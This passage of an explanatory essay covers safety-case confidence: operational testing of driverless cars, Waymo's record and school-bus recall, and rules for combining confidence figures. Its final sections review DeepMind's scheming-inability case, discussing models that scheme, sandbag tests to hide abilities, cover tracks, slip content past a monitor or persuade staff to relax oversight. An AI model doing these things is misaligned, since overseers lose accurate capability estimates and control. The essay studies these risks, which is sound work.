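After 1,000 successful tests, there is therefore only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 uses will all succeed.

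Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same rule to hours of flight. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which means about one per billion hours. To have even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the tests would still take more than a century.

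Assessors can approve aircraft because they don't rely on test results alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if assessors are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10 × n hours without failure likely. This result comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the worst result consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can justify.

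In this case, the worst result depends on the 5% chance that the system has a fault. Testing would probably have revealed a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that almost never does is unlikely to matter soon. The worst fault is somewhere in between. If p is the confidence that there are no critical faults and f is the failure rate of a faulty system, then after n successful tests:

chance of m more successes = [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ]

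Choosing the f that makes this as low as possible gives the last column below:

| Further use without failure | Chance with no other information | Worst case with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long as the tests | 91% | 99.8% |
| As long as the tests | 50% | 98.7% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the prior belief, which would guarantee at least 95% even without tests. The tests add most for the near future.

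Regulators can therefore begin with a small commitment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 series had made. The test flights cannot support confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type, but they may support confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in those months, that record supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this process bootstrapping and estimate that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start it.

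### When nobody can claim that there are no faults

Few engineers would be 95% confident that a driverless car's software contains no critical faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the weaker belief, held with confidence θ, that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' goal, ε. They also assume the rate cannot be below some tiny limit, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

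Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a required bound, p. If there have been no failures, the worst case is that a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than the bound, so that it is as likely as possible to pass the tests. This gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

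Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a car would have to drive without a fatality to support 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers in the United States in 2013. The goal was to be 100 times safer than that. For comparison, suppose the robot's engineers aimed for one failure in 100,000 stops and claim fewer than one in 10,000:

| Belief before testing | Robot stops needed | Car miles needed |
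|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 8,300 | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 57,000 | 476 million |
| None (classical statistical test) | 30,000 | 275 million |

Confidence has a different meaning in the last row. It means only that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

The 90% needs its own justification. Developers cannot yet prove that machine-learned driving software is correct, so Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on a simpler safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Ideally, this figure would come from the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults. Without such a record, it comes from expert judgement. The calculation does not correct for overconfidence in that judgement, and it never supports a claim stronger than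 the goal, however long the tests run.

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, independently of the others. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that if an assessor doubts this, the guaranteed confidence first rises as failure-free operation accumulates but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, but it could also mean that conditions have stayed easy. For example, the robot's 1,000 successful stops would be much weaker evidence if they all took place on the same empty pavement.

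### What one failure does

A single failure can greatly increase the evidence required. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 90% prior confidence, the car needs about 186 million miles if there are no fatalities and 3.9 billion if there is one. The assessor said only that a good car would meet the goal, which is consistent with believing that a good car would almost never kill anyone. To someone who believed that, one death would be strong evidence that the car was not good.

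Confidence can also depend on whether the records give the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that watches a driverless car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the records show only that it failed once, an assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. If they also give the type of failure, the guaranteed confidence may drop to zero permanently, because the assessor's stated beliefs leave open the possibility that a good monitor never makes that type of mistake.

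The zero means that the stated beliefs no longer guarantee any confidence in the monitor, not that the monitor is certainly bad. An assessor could restore some confidence with evidence that even good monitors sometimes make both types of mistake. A company with vague records might think it is being cautious while reaching a conclusion that better records would not support.

Even good records can be hard to interpret. If the robot brakes and nobody is hurt, the engineers still do not know whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing what would have happened if it had not braked, but the answer then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

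### Treatments that fail together

Suppose the company adds a second brake, and each brake fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together once in 10,000 uses. But suppose that whenever the first brake fails, there is a one in five chance that the second does too:

chance that both fail = 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The robot is 20 times more likely to be without brakes than it would be if the brakes failed independently. Separate tests of each brake could be accurate and still miss this. The brakes might share a battery, or both might have connectors that let in water. If an engineer finds water in one connector, confidence in both brakes should fall, even if only one has failed so far.

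Treatments for different hazards can also interfere with each other. If the thermal cut-off disconnects an overheating battery while the robot is moving, the emergency stop may lose power just when it is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to consider hazards "both individually and in combination".

Driverless cars often have one system that drives, another that checks its decisions and a fallback that brings the car to a safe state. If the driving system and the checker use the same camera, low sun could blind both. The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues include a safety monitor made up of several guards, and a side-claim must justify how the guards are combined. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that real failures may be correlated, which their main calculation does not allow for.

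An incident in Austin, Texas, shows another way two protections can fail together. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past, without crashing, while the bus's stop arms were still out.

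The remote worker was supposed to help when the software was unsure, but the worker's wrong answer cancelled the software's correct decision to stop. An engineer who multiplied the software's error rate by the worker's would greatly underestimate the risk of failure, because a single mistake by the worker was enough to cause one.

### The road record of driverless cars

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

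An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few data. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless vehicles studied.

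This is good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers where they have operated, but weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles in the table above, but the table's figure assumes no fatalities, a car that does not change and the average American death rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

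The record also combines many versions of the software. That is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but an assessor has to decide whether to trust the next version. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports a recall of more than 3,000 of the company's driving systems, covering software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the problem, in which case the millions of miles driven before it could not have revealed the problem.

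The problem was also hard to fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and believed that the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district told regulators that five more incidents occurred that month after Waymo said it had made the fix. The incident with the remote worker came two months later. It did not cause a crash, so it would not count against Waymo in the crash statistics, which can stay excellent even when a treatment fails repeatedly.

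Waymo uses its safety case and related methods to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses the crash record to check whether those methods worked.

### Test conditions that differ from use

The published comparison covers ordinary streets rather than motorways, and Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snow. A good record there is weaker evidence for a claim about motorways in a snowy city, though it is still some evidence.

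Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculated how much of this evidence an assessor can reuse in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). In their example, a car has driven safely through 1,000 situations in autumn and winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer are no more dangerous. Those 1,000 situations count as only about 120 in spring and summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about the new seasons.

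Zhao and colleagues found something similar for a move to a new city. After 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city, an assessor who was certain that the second was no more dangerous would need no more driving. An assessor who was 99% confident of this would need another 19 million miles, and one who was 80% confident would need 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles required in the first city because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the car there, but has only the comparison between cities to rely on in the second.

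A very long perfect record in the first city can even lower confidence that the car will be safe in the second. In the worst case, the record seems too good for a good car alone to explain, so the assessor becomes more inclined to think the first city was unusually easy. The same reasoning would apply if the company moved the robot from a quiet suburb, where it had an excellent record, to a busy market street.

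Machine-learned perception makes it harder to know which differences matter. People can usually say why rain affects a brake, but they may not know which features of an image a detector relies on. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In subjective logic, those counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because there were so many cones, but it doesn't account for whether the test images resembled real roads, so the researchers added uncertainty by judgement.

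### Updating confidence during operation

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then updated this opinion as the detector operated in a simulated car. They used a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement that has a threshold and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. Accident counts are one kind of indicator, but others can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

The method works as follows:

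1. In each video frame, the program compares the cones the detector missed with those actually present within a set distance. If it missed at least half, the frame counts as a violation.
2. After every 10 frames, the program turns the numbers of good frames and violations into an opinion about the indicator.
3. It adds this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim, which reduces uncertainty.
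4. If there were any violations, it moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator has failed.

Suppose the opinion about the claim is (0.80, 0, 0.20), and the next 10 frames contain one violation. Adding this evidence alone would give (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), so belief would rise despite the violation. The opinion about the indicator has a disbelief of 1/12. Moving that share of the belief to disbelief gives (0.78, 0.12, 0.10), so belief falls from 0.80 to 0.78. If all 10 frames had been good, belief would have risen to 0.90.

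Herd, Heinemann and colleagues wanted violations to have an immediate effect and successes to build confidence slowly, so they deliberately did not use a Bayesian update. In their simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered gradually, while uncertainty usually shrank. Uncertainty stayed higher in a short night-time scenario because there was little data.

The results show that the rule behaves as intended, but not that the resulting figure predicts failures. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but two groups recorded moments apart may show the same cones in the same light, so uncertainty can shrink too fast. The simulator also has a record of where every cone is. A real car has no such record and cannot reliably tell which cones it has missed. Engineers would need another sensor or people to check the recordings, and these could make mistakes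 too.

Even so, an indicator could be useful as an alarm. The robot's company could withdraw the robot from wet streets if its stopping distances started to increase, even if no one trusted the exact confidence figure.

### Repairing a weak case

Operating data can repair a safety case whose main fault is too little evidence. If the company has tested the brake only on dry ground, it could run the robot in the rain with an attendant ready to stop it. Enough successful stops by the brake would support the claim that it works in the rain.

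If the safety case rests on a mistake, operating data can reveal the mistake but not fix it. The school bus incidents showed that Waymo's treatment of the hazard was inadequate, but the company still had to change the system and then find evidence that the change worked, which data about the old version could not provide.

An assessor with only 10% prior confidence in the robot's brake would need 57,000 successful stops, and without an attendant, pedestrians would bear the risk of a failure while that evidence accumulated. Bootstrapping avoids much of this problem only if the safety case already justifies the first small period of use. A company that puts the robot into service without that justification may be lucky. A good first year would be a reason to trust the robot more in the second, but it would not show that the original case was sound, any more than the Nimrod's long flying record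 did.

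## How confidence in the parts becomes confidence in the whole

Suppose an assessor accepts all three confidence figures in the robot's safety case: 0.90 for the hazard list, 0.95 for the emergency stop and 0.98 for the thermal cut-off. The assessor still has to decide how confident to be that the robot is acceptably safe. The three figures can give an overall confidence anywhere from 0.83 to 0.9999, depending on the rule used to combine them.

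The rules disagree because they make different assumptions about how the parts depend on one another. Two claims may tend to be false together, perhaps because the same engineer checked both, or they may be unrelated. You can't tell which from the confidence figures for the individual claims. Supporters of Bayesian networks want someone who understands the system to specify how the claims are related. Many methods that allow for ignorance assume that the evidence is independent. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to judge the argument sound before combining any figures.

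### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

The robot's top-level claim needs all of its subclaims. The probability that two claims, A and B, are both true is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the truth of A makes no difference to B, the last term is just P(B), and the two figures can be multiplied. For the robot, this product rule gives:

confidence = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838

The second rule works with doubts, which are one minus the confidence figures. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot be more than the three doubts added together, because the sum counts every way of going wrong at least once. This gives the sum-of-doubts bound:

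confidence ≥ 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.83

The product rule assumes the claims are independent. However the claims depend on each other, the sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence in all three, and the lowest of the three figures, 0.90, gives an upper limit. Both limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore say only that the answer lies between 0.83 and 0.90.

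Barrett and colleagues blur this distinction by writing that the doubts add up exactly when they are independent, and by listing independence among the assumptions behind the bound. But if the robot's three doubts are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.838, or 0.162. The sum is 0.17 because it counts twice the cases in which two claims are false. It is exact only if no two of the claims can be false together. Bloomfield and Rushby correctly say that the bound requires no assumption about dependence, so an assessor can apply it without first arguing that the doubts are independent.

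Dependence can also work in the company's favour. If the stop and the cut-off could be inadequate only when the hazard list was incomplete too, confidence in all three claims would be 0.90. For the same three figures, mistakes that come together leave a better chance that there are none. (Discovering that one careless team did all the work should of course lower the figures themselves.)

Both rules calculate confidence that all the subclaims are true. In Assurance 2.0, the truth of the subclaims is enough to support the top-level claim, because Bloomfield and Rushby require the subclaims and side-claim to guarantee it. The robot might still be acceptably safe if the engineers had missed a hazard that turned out to be harmless. So 0.83 is a lower limit on confidence in safety, but 0.90 is not strictly an upper limit.

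### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on the fragment of their cyber-misuse case that covers the commitment to take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The fragment has seven parts that need a confidence figure: the evidence and a side-claim for each of three subclaims, plus a side-claim for the step that combines them.

With the figures Barrett and colleagues assumed for illustration, the product rule gave a confidence of about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than one, so the other rule gave no guaranteed minimum confidence. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they found that confidence in each of the seven parts would have to be about 99.3% under either rule, if it were the same for all of them. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the fragment is only a small piece of the full case.

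The requirement becomes stricter as the argument grows. The last row below uses 110 parts because the six published cases that Diemert and Weber counted had that many items of evidence on average:

| Parts, all of them needed | Needed in each for 95% overall | Product if each has 99% | Sum-of-doubts bound if each has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 97% | 97% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% |
| 110 | 99.95% | 33% | 0% |

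Despite these results, a large safety case may still be able to justify 95% confidence. If the doubts overlapped completely, 95% in each part would be enough for 95% overall, however many parts there were. The doubts in real arguments probably overlap only partly, and a developer who wanted to rely on the overlap would have to show that it exists. Barrett and colleagues point out that some arguments have several lines of support for one claim, which these two rules cannot represent.

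### Why a more thorough argument scores lower

Under either rule, adding a claim that is less than certain lowers the result. Suppose the robot's engineers think of the cyclist, make the robot brake more gently, and add a subclaim that this treats the hazard, with a confidence of 0.97. The product falls from 0.84 to 0.81, even though the company has found and treated a real danger.

The arithmetic is correct, but the engineers have changed only one of the figures that should change. The danger to cyclists used to be part of the 0.10 of doubt about the hazard list. Now that it has its own subclaim, the engineers may have reason to be more confident that the longer list is complete. If they raise that figure from 0.90 to about 0.93, the total does not change. Neither rule includes this step, and an engineer who had just discovered a missing hazard might well prefer to lower the figure.

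The calculated confidence also falls when developers replace one large step of reasoning with several small ones that are easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby used to let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They found that both rules always gave very low confidence in the top-level claim, and that the result hardly depended on the shape of the argument. Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives the same product whether the claims cover different hazards or all support the same conclusion in different ways, even though extra claims ought to raise confidence in the second case.

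### Two lines of support for one claim

The company might support its claim about the emergency stop with both braking tests and a mathematical proof about the control software. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If the doubts about the two legs were independent and either leg alone were enough to support the claim, engineers could multiply the doubts. Two legs with a doubt of 0.12 each would then leave a doubt of 0.0144. Guiochet and colleagues also multiply the doubts in their rule for alternative arguments.

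Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined whether real arguments could be this good. Their example was an argument that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One leg of the argument was a long series of tests without a failure. The other was verification, a proof that the system satisfies its specification. The tests could mislead if the oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct, was wrong. The proof could mislead if the specification was wrong. Since engineers usually work out the oracle from the specification, an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

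They built a Bayesian network for this argument, but instead of only entering numbers they derived a formula for the final doubt. It has twelve adjustable quantities, such as the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Two of their examples, each with 4,602 successful tests, gave these doubts about the claim:

| Example | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both | The two doubts multiplied |
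|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

In the first example, adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts would make the combined argument seem seven times better than it is.

The second example looks more encouraging, and Littlewood and Wright call it reasonably plausible. But its inputs oddly give the oracle a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong and a 38% chance if the specification is right. They describe the association between the two as positive, and expected it to be so in practice, but these probabilities make it negative. If the association is reversed and the overall chance of each error stays the same, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09 instead of 0.045. The second leg then removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly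 two-thirds.

### When good news lowers confidence

A system with two independent ways to shut down is never less reliable than the better of the two. Littlewood and Wright expected something similar for arguments, and found that it is not always true. In one example, they calculated confidence in the claim at four stages:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful proof only | 0.9659 |
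| 10,006 successful tests only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

The proof and the tests each raise confidence on their own. But an assessor who has seen the tests becomes less confident after learning that the proof also succeeded.

This happens because a successful proof suggests that the specification may be wrong. In this example, the expert thinks the system very probably has a fault, even if only a minor one. If the specification is correct, an attempted proof would nearly always expose the fault, so its chance of success is under 1%. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and then the tests do not show much either.

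Tests alone can have a similar effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long run of successes made it more likely that the oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright searched for these examples by computer and admitted that some of the beliefs in them looked unrealistic. They took no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. They also found no example in which successful tests lowered confidence after a successful proof, and they proved that this cannot happen in their model when the claim is that the system never fails. So the reversals may be rare in practice.

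Littlewood and Wright's results limit what any simple rule can do, because the combined confidence from two legs of an argument depends on what the legs have in common as well as on the confidence from each. They found no standard way to build a model of the combined argument from models of the separate legs, so somebody has to study how the legs are connected.

### Four cases instead of one rule

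In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method in which the assessor chooses a formula for each step according to how its subclaims work together. They start from "concerns", or situations where the claim would be false. Each concern has some probability, and confidence in the claim grows as the subclaims eliminate concerns.

In the table, c is confidence in a subclaim, d is doubt about it and w is the share of the concerns that it covers:

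| Case | How the subclaims work together | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | They address the same concerns in independent ways | 1 − d₁ × d₂ | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Partitioned | Each addresses a separate share of the concerns | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5% |
| Containment | One eliminates every concern that the others do | The largest c | 90%, 85% and 80% give 90% |
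| Cumulative | Each relies on the success of the ones before it | c₁ × (c₂ given c₁) × (c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | 48% × 81% × 56% = 22% |

After using the formula, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim.

In the cumulative example, taken from the cyber-misuse fragment, the developer has to detect an attack, then revise the safety case, then take the model offline. Barrett and colleagues worried that these subclaims were not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that multiplying the confidence figures is exactly right here, because the figure for each later step is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Their old rule therefore still applies, but only in this one of the four cases.

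In the diversity example, testing and an automatic analysis of the program's code support the claim that the software contains no unreachable code. The side-claim is that the two methods are different enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that confidence in it is 90%. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%, so adding the analysis lowers confidence from the 95% that testing provided by itself. Their comment is that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. If the methods turn out to be too similar, the company still has its test results, and counting those would give (0.90 × 99.5%) + (0.10 × 95%), or about 99%.

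The accuracy of the formula for diversity also depends on whether the subclaims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the formula gives 74% for two subclaims with 49% confidence each, although the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. They suggest that an assessor who cannot tell how closely the subclaims are related should try several possibilities and investigate further if the results differ greatly.

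They see little use for the containment case except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence. It is usually cautious, but not in Littlewood and Wright's example. There, the tests alone gave 0.9996 and the proof alone gave 0.9659. The containment formula therefore gives 0.9996 for the two together, but combining them actually gave 0.9671. Under the formula, a concern stays eliminated once a subclaim has eliminated it, but in that example the second piece of evidence brought an old concern back.

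### The right case for a list of hazards

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a list of hazards as a partitioned case. Two hazards give three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both at once. The side-claim is that these parts do not overlap and leave nothing out, so doubt about missing hazards is doubt about the side-claim.

For the robot, suppose that collision accounts for 70% of the concern and battery fire for 30%, and leave out the chance of both at once to keep the sum short:

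(0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.98) × 0.90 = 0.959 × 0.90 = 0.863

This is a little higher than the 0.838 from the product rule, but the 0.959 is too high. The robot is acceptably safe only if the emergency stop is adequate, and the engineers are only 0.95 confident that it is. Under the upper Fréchet limit, their confidence that both treatments are adequate cannot exceed their confidence in either one.

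The claim that every hazard has an adequate treatment depends on all the treatments at once, so the assessor should add the doubts, or multiply the confidences if the treatments really are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby's condition that all the subclaims must be true supports this, although they keep that condition for the logical check and deliberately use a different interpretation for the numbers. An average would suit the claim that the robot will cope with its next dangerous situation, because that situation will be either a possible collision or a battery fire, and the company can weight each by how often it happens.

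Choosing the case is not easy even for the method's inventors. To estimate confidence that a program is correct, Bloomfield and Rushby average 99% for the specification, 97% for passing the tests and 92% for the oracle, which gives 96%. The three figures do not represent separate shares of the risk, because a wrong specification can cause a wrong oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this dependence and recommend a Bayesian network for such arguments.

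### The reply to the NASA counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby say their method is not susceptible to the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway published in 2016. This is true of one counterexample and partly true of the others.

The method passes the test with the doubtful hazard list. Completeness is a side-claim, so the method multiplies confidence in the treatments by confidence in the list. This gives 76.5% for the original example and 0.09% when the assessor almost completely distrusts the list.

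The partitioned formula does less well when the proof for one hazard is worthless but the evidence for many others is good. With equal weights, it is the same average that Ayoub and colleagues used, so it gives the same 0.765 for the 21 hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They argue that nobody would get as far as the calculation, because an assessor would already have judged the subclaim false or unsupported and stopped.

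That is a good answer to the example, because the investigation happens before anyone can cite a high figure to avoid it. But it depends entirely on the people who check the argument, and it protects least against claims that are merely doubtful. Suppose that 19 treatments have 99% confidence and one has 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby give no figure below which a claim stops counting as true, so an assessor might accept the one at 60%. The average confidence would then be 97%, while the product would be 50%.

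The last counterexample concerns regrouping. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the engineers divide the first into ten smaller subclaims, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They argue that dividing a claim would change the confidence, just as a tenth of a test campaign provides less confidence than the whole campaign.

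This may be true of test campaigns, but it does not apply to hazards. If the company splits collision into narrower hazards, the same braking tests may support all the new claims, so the figures need not fall. The weights provide a better defence. If the ten pieces share the half of the risk that the first subclaim covered, the result stays at 72.5%. The counterexample therefore works against a plain average, which Bloomfield and Rushby use in several of their own examples, but not against weights that follow the risk.

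They still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks, because both are very sensitive to a weak subclaim. An assessor who saw 97% from one rule and 50% from another would want to know which of the twenty treatments was responsible.

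## Whether confidence is possible for AI systems that nobody fully understands

An engineer who knows how a robot's brake works can usually explain why it passed a test and predict when it might fail. Nobody can reliably do this for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data rather than writing the rules the models follow, so they can observe a model's behavior much more easily than they can explain it.

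Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the developers have dealt with them. They wrote this mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls. If frontier AI has to meet the same standard, nobody can currently have justified confidence that a frontier model is safe.

Other researchers think developers need less understanding if tests show that a model is unable to cause the harm. An assessor who does not understand the delivery robot's software can still be confident that the robot cannot break down a locked door, because its motor is too weak. This kind of argument also does not depend on what the system would try to do. The weak motor is a physical reason for the robot's limit, but developers know of no similar reason why a language model could not hack a computer. They have to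 infer that limit from the tasks that the model fails.

### What counts as understanding

Engineers never understand everything about a complex system. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding depends on models that are "true enough" for their purpose. The robot's engineers might assume that all pavements are flat when they calculate stopping distances. No pavement is perfectly flat, but the assumption does no harm in a flat town and could kill someone in a hilly one. By this standard, people can understand a frontier model well enough to make a decision without being able to explain every calculation inside it, as long as their simplifications don't hide anything that matters to the decision.

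Bloomfield also worries that a good safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. People used to need that understanding to write one, but AI tools can now produce safety documents that look coherent. Reviewers may then think they understand the system because the text is fluent. Psychologists have found that people often think they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

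*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the person who approves a system should write down what they understand, so that others can check it. That person would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, the manager of the robot company might have to predict what the robot would do if its camera failed in the rain.

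They worked through this method for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They devised tests for the decision-maker but did not try them on anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish someone who really understands from someone who has only been briefed well. They also suggest that discovering that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI may be useful. This would help an assessor who is free to refuse the system, but it would make little difference if the company had already decided to deploy it.

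### Arguments that a model cannot do the harm

The UK AI Security Institute helped to develop Goemans and colleagues' template for a safety case about cyberattacks. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the top-level claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the model, even without safeguards, would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack, and the circular argument about monitoring arises in this second subclaim.

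Test results support the first subclaim. For example, the developer might report that the model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on tasks about finding weaknesses in software. The developer still has to argue that a model with this score would not help a real attacker. It might help if attackers have their own data for improving the model, or if the average score hides one dangerous skill.

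In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about a different danger. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and the case concerned the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in use inside the company. The argument was as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them.
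2. The model failed tests of stealth and tests of situational awareness, so it lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm.

If the first step is right, the developer needs to be right about only one of the two abilities. If the doubt about each were 0.20 and the doubts were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 0.04.

But the doubts are probably not independent, because a model might sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on tests. A model that sandbagged successfully would have recognised the tests and hidden its abilities, so it would probably have both situational awareness and stealth. If half of each 0.20 came from the chance of sandbagging, the combined doubt would be about 0.11 instead of 0.04. These figures are invented, but they show why two sets of tests can provide much less reassurance than they seem to.

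### What outside reviewers thought of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each worked on it about a day a week for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield co-invented and that DeepMind had not set out to follow. Their complaints that DeepMind's diagram broke the method's rules therefore matter less than their objections to the argument and evidence.

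The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and making its tests public, but they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident.

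The reviewers listed 20 doubts about the argument, 10 of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Several concerned DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing so. The reviewers replied that in July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a software error, although that loss is below their own threshold for severe harm.

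Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would have succeeded. But a saboteur would not need exceptional stealth if one harmful change could pass ordinary checks. The reviewers also argued that a model with only one of the two abilities might still be dangerous. A model with little situational awareness could learn what it needed from its instructions, and a model with little stealth could persuade employees to relax oversight. If they are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities.

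The situational awareness tests were also less varied than they looked, because nine of the eleven required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that was well aware of its situation might still fail these tests because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitoring program.

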